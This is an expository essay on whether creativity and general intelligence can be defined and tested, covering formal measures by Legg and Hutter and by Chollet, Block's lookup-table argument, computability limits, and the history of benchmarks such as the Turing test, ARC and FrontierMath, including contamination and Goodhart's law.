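Suppose that a program writes 200 limericks, and judges rate each one's typicality and value from 0 to 1. An examiner sets the typicality threshold β at 0.3, the value threshold γ at 0.7 and the required proportion θ at 0.1. If 24 limericks have a typicality below 0.3 and a value above 0.7, the proportion is 0.12 and the program meets the criterion. Other criteria compare the output with the examples that guided the program's design, so that the program gets no credit for copying them.

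Ritchie's formulas are exact, but they only add up decisions that judges have already made about which limericks are good, so they do not refute the claim that no rule can separate creative work from the rest. Ritchie also lets whoever uses the criteria choose the three thresholds. He makes the judgments and thresholds explicit, so two people who disagree about a program can find out whether they disagree about which limericks are good or about how many good ones the program must produce.

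Anna Jordanous, another computer scientist, proposed a procedure called SPECS, in which researchers first define creativity for the field where their program works, then state the standards they will use to test for it, and only then test the program. She offers a set of components of creativity as a starting point, drawn from her analysis of the language people use to write about it. She used the procedure to compare three systems that improvise music. Kantosalo and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that researchers should present a system and its evaluation together with a definition of creativity that suits the context.

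Researchers who state their standards before seeing a program's output can't choose standards to suit it. But the standards may still be the wrong ones, and a program could break them in a way that its audience comes to admire. Researchers who define creativity separately for each context have stopped looking for one rule that covers every field.

### No definition, but perhaps reliable judgement

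Michael Guerzhoy, in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive* (2026), suggests that a rule separating creative work from the rest may be hard to find because creativity is a family resemblance concept. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein introduced this idea with the example of games, which share no single feature but resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Guerzhoy counts a program as creative if human judges consider it creative, and asks whether anyone could reconstruct a formal definition from their judgements.

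Guerzhoy argues that creativity belongs to a program together with the data it has seen, not to any single thing it makes, because a program that produced the same excellent poem every time would not be creative. Researchers would therefore have to compare many complicated programs, each with a large body of past data, to find what creative programs have in common. He thinks this might be too hard even for ordinary programs, and he does not rest his case on the theorems that make such comparisons impossible in general. He says only that a definition "might be elusive", and that his argument applies to general intelligence only insofar as that includes creativity.

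His main analogy is with SAT solvers. These programs search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions together, for instance that no teacher or room has two classes at the same time. Good solvers handle enormous problems, but nobody has a theory of what makes a solver good, partly because each does well on some kinds of problem and badly on others.

The analogy also suggests a limit to what follows from Guerzhoy's argument. For decades, researchers have held competitions for SAT solvers. The organisers run every program on the same problems with the same time limit and count how many it solves, so they can tell which solvers are good without a theory of what makes them good. A computer can check whether a solution meets the conditions, and judges of creativity often have no such check. But people also reliably judge many things they can't define. Native speakers of English agree that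 "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" sounds wrong, though most could not state the rule.

*Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* proposes using prototypes of creativity instead of a definition. Researchers would ask people for typical examples of creativity and their features, and count a new case as creative if it shares enough of those features. Shakespeare would then be a central case, and a child who mends his tricycle bell for the first time would be a less typical one. This would explain why people disagree most about borderline cases. But a weighted count of shared features with a pass mark is itself a rule, and it might well reject work that resembles nothing before it. People could revise their prototypes, as the paper allows, but only after seeing the new work.

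The lack of a definition therefore does not show that judgement is unreliable. Having a definition does not make it reliable either, since psychologists have their standard one and the two sets of experts in the Stanford experiment still disagreed about how novel the model's ideas were. Researchers can measure how reliable judges are without settling what creativity is, by asking them to mark the same work separately and comparing the results. Close agreement would make a panel usable in a test but would not prove the panel right, since most of the botanists who came across Mendel's paper wrongly agreed that it was not worth pursuing.

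## Fixed definitions of general intelligence and the limits of finite tests

Nobody has defined creativity in a way that an examiner can apply without judging the work herself, but general intelligence has at least two definitions exact enough to write as formulas. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published one in 2007 and François Chollet published another in 2019, both before anyone had built the systems that people now want to test. Neither formula depends on knowing what an intelligent system will say or do. But an examiner who accepted either one would still have no finite test that settled how intelligent a system is.

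### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, a chess program or anything else that receives information and acts on it. An environment can be a game, a maze or a whole simulated world. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

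Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ if it goes on playing for ever.
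- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that expects simple rules will score better on average if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

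Suppose only two environments exist, both adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples, and a perfect agent would earn 1 in each. In the button game, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward now, or climb without reward and earn a larger one on the way down. If the shortest programs for the two games are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be much longer), their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A learns patterns quickly but never plans ahead, while Agent B plans ahead but is slow to notice patterns.

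| | Button game | Slide game | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/32 | Score with weights 1/32 and 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.113 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.106 and B scores 0.075, so A is more intelligent. If the slide game has the shorter program, as in the last column, B scores higher, although neither agent has changed.

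This matters because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter use the term "reference machine" for the idealised computer that runs the programs, and their definition is incomplete until someone chooses one. Changing the machine can alter the lengths only by a limited amount, because a translation program of fixed length can convert one machine's programs to run on the other. But even a limited change can reverse the ranking of two agents, as it does here. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose.

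Even after choosing a reference machine, nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of these. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can produce estimates that approach the true value, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is.

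Legg and Hutter knew this and said they were offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence, roughly, one with no regularity that a program could use to compress it. Statisticians can check a sequence for many kinds of regularity, but one that passes every check may still have a pattern nobody looked for. The digits of π, for instance, pass the usual checks, yet a short program generates them all. If statisticians had defined randomness as passing those checks, they would have to call π's digits random. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the strong definition and accept that tests for it will be imperfect. They suggest trying an agent on a large sample of environments and combining its results.

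The definition is still useful for comparing agents in theory. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, still think this theory describes the endpoint of machine intelligence.

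Legg and Hutter say creativity matters to their measure only to the extent that it affects performance, although they expect the effect to be significant. Deutsch would probably object that the environment sets the rewards, so an agent that abandoned the button game to invent a better one would score lower.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and probably could have learned many other things. A chess program may not be able to learn other things. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

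He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out some details about the different ways training can go, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

"Value" is how much the examiner cares about the task. "Priors" measures how much of a solution the system already contained before training, and "experience" measures how much new, relevant information it received during training. Chollet expresses priors and experience as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

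Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program that would still be missing given the untrained system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. A task is difficult in Chollet's sense when the simplest program that fits the training data does poorly on new cases. For example, suppose training shows a system two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The rule "true if above 0" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

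Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. The fraction in the formula is 0.3/0.3 = 1 for the first system and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the second, so the faster learner is twice as intelligent on this task.

To apply the formula exactly, a tester would need to know:

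- which tasks to include, and how much each one matters;
- the shortest adequate solution to each task, which nobody can compute in general, for the same reason as with Kolmogorov complexity;
- how much of each solution the system contained at the start;
- how much each piece of its training told it that it did not already know.

An evaluator of a language model trained on much of the internet would have to work out how that training text bears on every task. She could count the text as priors or as experience, but she could not leave it out.

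Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is "generally impractical". He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and stating what those priors are. To compare systems with people, he suggests using as priors what developmental psychologists think infants know about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He also requires test tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise build the solutions into the system. His ARC puzzles were an attempt to meet these conditions.

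Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours no species, whereas Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is necessary because human tasks are the only ones we can assess meaningfully. He does not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

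### Block's lookup table

Chollet's demand for unfamiliar tasks guards against an obvious way to cheat. Anyone who knows the questions on a finite test can pass it with a table of stored answers. A table for 300 questions needs 300 rows, and a program only has to find the right row.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a lookup table could pass even a test of open conversation. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts with the weaknesses of human judges in the Turing test. Judges may fail an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or pass a mindless one. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist mainly by picking out key words, so that a sentence containing "father" got one of its stock replies about fathers. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considers a stricter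 standard, which requires a machine to be able to respond sensibly to anything a judge might say, whether or not the judge says it.

Block then imagines a machine that meets this standard for conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. Block denies that the machine is intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produced it, so no pattern of behaviour is enough by itself.

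Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine really succeeds in a huge range of environments, they count it as intelligent even if it uses a gigantic table. This is reasonable for someone who wants a useful machine. It does not help an examiner who has seen only some of the machine's behaviour, because the table may cover only her test, just as Block's machine would have no replies after the first hour.

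### Why nobody could store the table

The table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of strings of 100 words is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

Most of these are nonsense, but a huge number remain even after the nonsense is removed. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. A hundred words, which take less than a minute to say, are about 600 characters long. This suggests there are roughly 2⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, strings of that length that read like ordinary English. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

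The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the size of the table to defend the Turing test. Philosophers commonly hold that passing the test could never be sufficient for intelligence, but people also feel strongly that a machine that really passed would deserve to be called intelligent. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) tries to reconcile these views. Shieber replies to Block that no physical system could store the table, so a machine that keeps answering sensibly when it can't predict the questions must have a more compact way of producing the answers.

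An interactive proof is a procedure in which one party convinces another by answering random questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims to see a difference. She tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls behind her back, then shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. If he were guessing, he would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers are enough to convince her because he cannot know the coin tosses beforehand, but they would prove nothing if he had seen a list of the swaps.

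Block could accept all this, because he was asking what intelligence is, and even an impossible machine can be a good counterexample to a definition. An examiner is testing a real machine, so she can rule out a complete table, which would be too large to fit in the universe. But that doesn't show that the machine is intelligent. It might combine a large store of common answers with a few general tricks, which would be enough to pass if judges tended to ask the same sorts of questions.

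### What 300 passes out of 300 show

Hidden random tasks also let an examiner say how strong her evidence is. Suppose that she has a very large store of secret tasks, draws 300 at random, and the system passes them all. If it would have failed 1% of the tasks in the store, its chance of a perfect score would have been

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This is just under 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. With a perfect score on n tasks, the bound is roughly 3/n. She would need about 3,000 tasks to bring it down to 0.1%, and no finite number would bring it to zero.

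The calculation assumes that she tests one system once. If developers submitted twenty versions, each with a 1% failure rate, and she drew new tasks for each, the chance that at least one got a perfect score by luck would be about 63%, and the developers could then advertise that version.

A more serious limit is that the result applies only to the distribution the tasks came from, meaning the kinds of task in the store and how often each kind comes up. Suppose one task in 200 needs a really new idea, and the system fails all of those and passes everything else. It would still have a 22% chance of a perfect score. If the examiner cares about new ideas, she should draw more of the tasks that need them, but to do that she has to know what those tasks look like.

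The argument against a fixed test is that nobody can finish the list of tasks it should cover, because general intelligence is supposed to include the ability to handle kinds of problem that nobody has thought of yet. An examiner in 1900 could not have included debugging a computer program in her test, although some people alive then could have learned to do it. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every environment that a program can describe, but only by giving more weight to environments with short programs, which may have little to do with what people want an AGI for. Chollet's human tasks are more relevant, but the list of human tasks keeps growing.

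The claim that no finite test can establish general intelligence seems true if "establish" means "prove", but it is much weaker if it means that no finite test can provide good evidence. Medical schools test students on known diseases and reasonably expect those who do well to learn about new diseases later. This works because examiners know a lot about how abilities go together in people. They know less about this in AI systems, so the same score justifies less confidence in an AI system's untested abilities.

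Chojecki (2025) argues in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* that a finite set of tests can establish much more. The paper treats tests as points in a space, with similar tests close together. If a system's score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then its score on an untried test is within L × d of its score on a tried test at distance d. For example, if L is 0.5 and every test in a region is within 0.1 of one the examiner has used, the examiner knows the system's score on every test in that region to within 0.05.

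The conclusion follows from the assumption, but a sceptic would dispute the assumption. TimSort worked on almost every list but crashed on a few large ones with an unusual order, so performance can fall suddenly between very similar tasks. An examiner would also need to know L, and a finite number of scores can't rule out a sudden drop between them. Chojecki says researchers still have to work out where real benchmarks belong in the space, and he doubts that any single test will capture progress towards AGI.

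### How a system solved the problem

An examiner could worry less about untried tasks if she knew how the system had solved the ones she tried. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that she can't learn this from the system's success, because it may have used a general method or one that works only on that test. He calls it a logical fallacy to conclude that a system is generally intelligent because it passed a test that a generally intelligent system would pass. It is like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have been washing a car.

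Roitblat's best example is a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The question is whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Someone could also notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, and that the missing corners were the same colour, so the remaining squares can't all be paired. Or a system could have read the answer on the internet. All three methods give the answer "no", so the answer alone doesn't show which one was used.

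Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is generally intelligent, but it can still be good evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the system would be to pass without general intelligence. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass 90% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of general intelligence by 90. If the questions have leaked and the narrow system would also pass 90% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

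Roitblat's puzzle also shows how an examiner can learn something about a system's method by varying the problem. She could use a much larger board, on which trying every arrangement would take far too long but the argument about colours would work just as quickly. She could also remove two squares of different colours, so that the dominoes can cover the board and a system that had memorised "no" would fail. Each variation rules out some narrow methods, but she can never try every variation.

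Roitblat's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that benchmarks usually contain well-structured problems, where someone has already decided what counts as a solution and which steps are possible. He thinks much of human intelligence goes into getting a problem into that form. Before engineers can protect Venice from flooding, for instance, somebody has to decide whether to build barriers, raise the city or reduce carbon emissions. A test with fixed scoring will tend to leave this work out, because the designer has to do it to write the scoring. Roitblat's claim that current models could not solve insight problems with no known answer looks much weaker now that models have settled several of Erdős's open conjectures. But people had already stated those conjectures precisely, so the results do not answer his point about structure.

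### What computability theory adds

Some theorems about computers seem to imply a stronger result, that testing for general intelligence is impossible in principle. The most relevant is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

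No program can determine, for every other program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Suppose one could. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that takes a list, runs P on x, and sorts the list if P finishes. If P finishes on x, Q sorts correctly; otherwise, Q never produces any output. Checking whether Q sorts correctly would therefore determine whether P finishes on x. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P and x.

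If general intelligence is also a property of what a program computes, no universal examiner for it can exist either. But we can conclude little from this about any particular system. De Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues proved that their repaired version of TimSort no longer crashes, although no program can decide for every program whether it will ever crash. The theorem also covers only decisions that are always right, and an examiner may be content with strong evidence. She can easily check whether a system passes a fixed test within a time limit by running the system.

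It is also unclear whether Rice's theorem applies. If Block is right that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, two programs with identical outputs could differ in intelligence, and the theorem does not cover such a property. Contrary to an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has traits such as being intelligent, moral or safely contained. Some of these traits may still be undecidable, but that would have to be shown for each one.

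The mathematician Emil Post introduced what he called "creative sets" in 1944. A set C of whole numbers is creative if it meets two conditions. First, a program can list its members, so that every member eventually appears. Second, a computable rule can take any program that lists only numbers outside C and produce another number outside C that the program never lists. Therefore, no fixed procedure can list all the numbers outside C without also listing some members of C.

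The standard example of C is the set of programs that finish when given their own number as input. Suppose a procedure lists only programs outside C, which run forever on their own numbers. It can be turned into a program, number e, that finishes on exactly the numbers in the list. If e finished on its own number, it would be in the list, and so would run forever on its own number, which is a contradiction. So e runs forever on its own number and is missing from the list. If e is added, the same argument shows that the longer list is missing another program outside C.

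Post thought this showed that mathematical thinking must remain essentially creative. The theorem does resemble the idea that a fixed list will always leave out some new work, but the resemblance is limited because the missing number comes from a mechanical rule, so finding it takes no creativity in the ordinary sense. To apply the theorem to art or science, someone would have to represent works as numbers and show that the good ones behave like the numbers outside C. Even that would rule out only a procedure that lists every good work and no bad ones. An examiner might still have excellent reasons for thinking that a particular work is good, just as people can prove that many particular programs run for ever even though no procedure can list all of them and nothing else.

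## What happened to tests of machine intelligence that were fixed in advance

A finite test cannot prove that a system is generally intelligent, but it might provide good evidence. Researchers have been proposing such tests since 1950, and machines have now passed several. Most people did not conclude that those machines were generally intelligent, and they disagree about whether the fault lies with the tests, the machines or the critics.

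### Chess and the Turing test

In 1958 the computer scientists Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

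After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that chess soon mattered much less in discussions of intelligence.

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing offered it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, but he did not set a pass mark.

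Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego ran the test in 2025. Each judge held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to behave like a shy young person who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time.

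A judge who can't tell a machine from a person should pick the machine half the time. The judges picked it 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. The test therefore seems to measure how well a candidate matches the judges' idea of how people type. The same model scored 36% or 73% depending only on its instructions about style. Scientific American notes that the result barely made the news.

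### Three versions of ARC

Chollet released the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule, such as filling in each enclosed shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles should not help much. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, preferred tests of this kind to single tasks such as making coffee, partly because neither a system nor its developers need to know the puzzles beforehand.

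AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that the best score rose only from 20% to about 34% between 2020 and early 2024, although developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger over that period. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, credits the first version with showing exactly when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. The foundation did not call o3 an AGI, and it released a harder set of puzzles three months later.

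The third version uses simple computer games instead of puzzles. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or goals, so they have to work out what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with human players.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
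| Early score | 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | About 0.5% (best model at launch) |
| Later score | 55.5% (best contest entry, 2024) | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The early ARC-AGI-2 score comes from eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, the July score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the last row from ARC Prize's *Results*. Contest entries can't be compared directly with commercial models, because entrants work with little computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost of the 24% entry at $0.20 per puzzle.

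The most disputed scores are those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test, and it determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and used OpenAI's method of condensing long histories. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

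The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The other harness is probably fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize fixed the games and the scoring before it tested Astra, but it was still working out the test conditions. In July, OpenAI had complained that the official harness handicapped its models, and Chollet replied that general-purpose settings were acceptable if every customer could use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* treated his reply as a concession.

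With the second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It says that it said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and goals.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Tier 4 to test whether models could do research-level mathematics. When it launched in July 2025, it had 50 problems with definite answers that a program could check, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Three months later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer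 distinguish the best models from one another.

Astra did far worse on Epoch's open Erdős problems. The Tier 4 problems were difficult, but their authors already knew the answers. Nearly full marks on them therefore did not mean that Astra could settle most of the questions mathematicians care about. (Neither can any mathematician, so the low score on the Erdős problems does not show that the model is worse than people.)

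### A criterion written out in full

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has to write its criteria carefully because somebody must eventually decide which forecasters were right. Since 2020 it has asked when a "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. One system must be able to do four things that the question treats as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
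- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

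The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name objects while it plays the game, according to the explanation that the software designer Andy Matuschak reproduces.

All four conditions work less well as tests now than when they were set. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so forecasters have to guess what would have won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Loebner condition was the hardest because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 has since fooled most judges for five minutes, but experts with more time might have identified it as a machine.

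The other three have different problems. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, thinks GPT-3 had already passed the Winograd challenge. But GPT-3 scored only about 78% on WinoGrande, the version used as an example in the question. Later models have done better, although by then the sentences had been public for years. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 700 in SAT mathematics, well above the 600 listed in the question as the 75th percentile. But the question originally also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't check.

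Mollick regards the Atari game as the only condition left. A hundred hours of play is about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, and the specialised programs that first mastered the game needed far more. A current language model might need less play, perhaps because it has read guides to the game, but developers have little reason to run the trial. The "unified" condition does not guarantee generality, because a developer could meet it by training one existing model on all four tasks without making it any better at a fifth.

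Metaculus accepts a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Three people may therefore decide whether a criterion full of exact numbers has been met. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page on a betting site, records that Metaculus forecasters once expected weak AGI on 18 October 2025. By July 2026 their estimate had moved to August 2028, although models had improved greatly. Some of the delay probably reflects doubt about how anyone will settle the question.

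### Ten abilities and one average

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid relying on a few tasks by using a test battery that covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 averaged 27% and GPT-5 averaged 58%.

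Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average hides gaps. GPT-5 scored 0% for storing long-term memories, 30% for speed, 40% for both retrieval and vision, and 60% for hearing, while its other five scores averaged 82%. A person who could not form new long-term memories would need constant care, even if she were very good at mathematics. Fourati argues that one strong ability should not make up for the lack of another.

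He proposes a family of averages that depend on a number p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count more. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another averages 50 when p is 1, 30 when p approaches 0, and 18 when p is −1. Fourati takes the mean of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

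The new figures depend on some arbitrary choices, such as the range of p. Another is the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for scores of zero, because a single zero would otherwise make the average zero whenever p is 0 or less. He reports 16% for GPT-5 at p = 0, and a substitute ten times smaller would lower that result by about a fifth. He finds it encouraging that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but these percentages measure different things, and within about a year other models scored over 90% on the same puzzles.

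Fourati's objection affects how people should describe partial progress, but not the pass mark of 100%, because a system needs full marks for all ten abilities to score 100% on any of these averages.

### How good tests go bad

Chess failed as a test because people expected a program that played well to have the other abilities of a good human player. Hawkins (2025) argues in *Improving AGI Evaluation* that researchers keep designing tests from their intuitions about intelligence and that such tests have a poor record. McPherson warned in 2021 that people might later "downgrade" tasks that seemed to require general intelligence.

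A different problem arises when developers aim for a high score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually summarized as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before developers know about a puzzle test, a system that does well on it probably learns new rules well. Once they know about it, they can raise the score either by improving the system's ability to learn or by training it on millions of similar puzzles. The second method is often cheaper, so scores can rise much faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

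ARC became this kind of target. In 2024 ARC Prize knew of at least eight organisations with over $1 million in funding that were trying to solve it, and the 2025 contest, with a grand prize of $700,000, drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. ARC Prize wants its tests to attract researchers to the right problem, and some of the progress extended beyond ARC, since the methods behind o3 also made models much better at mathematics and programming.

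Test questions can also leak into training data even when no one is targeting the test, because developers collect text from the internet that may include old exams and discussions of their answers. Test designers guard against this by keeping questions secret. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private puzzles and another 120 that ARC Prize calls semi-private, because it has to send them to companies' computers to test their models. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a developer pays for the test. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though Epoch withheld some.

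Finally, the test may contain errors. Unlike leaks, errors usually make a good system look worse. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a mathematician who answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 100% was probably trained on the key.

### Poor tests, moving goalposts or real progress

One reading of this history is that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. That is clearly right about chess and largely right about the Turing test. It is partly right about ARC as well, because success on one version has not guaranteed success on the next. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, a model called Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model released in October scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Someone who had taken about 80% on the second version as a sign of a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems would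 have expected much better. (The results do not state which harness each model used, and an unsuitable one could explain some of the gap.)

Others blame the critics. A Scientific American article quotes a friend of its writer who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and that people change the standard every time AI improves. Hofstadter has argued that people reclassify a skill as merely mechanical once a machine has it, so that they can still see humans as special.

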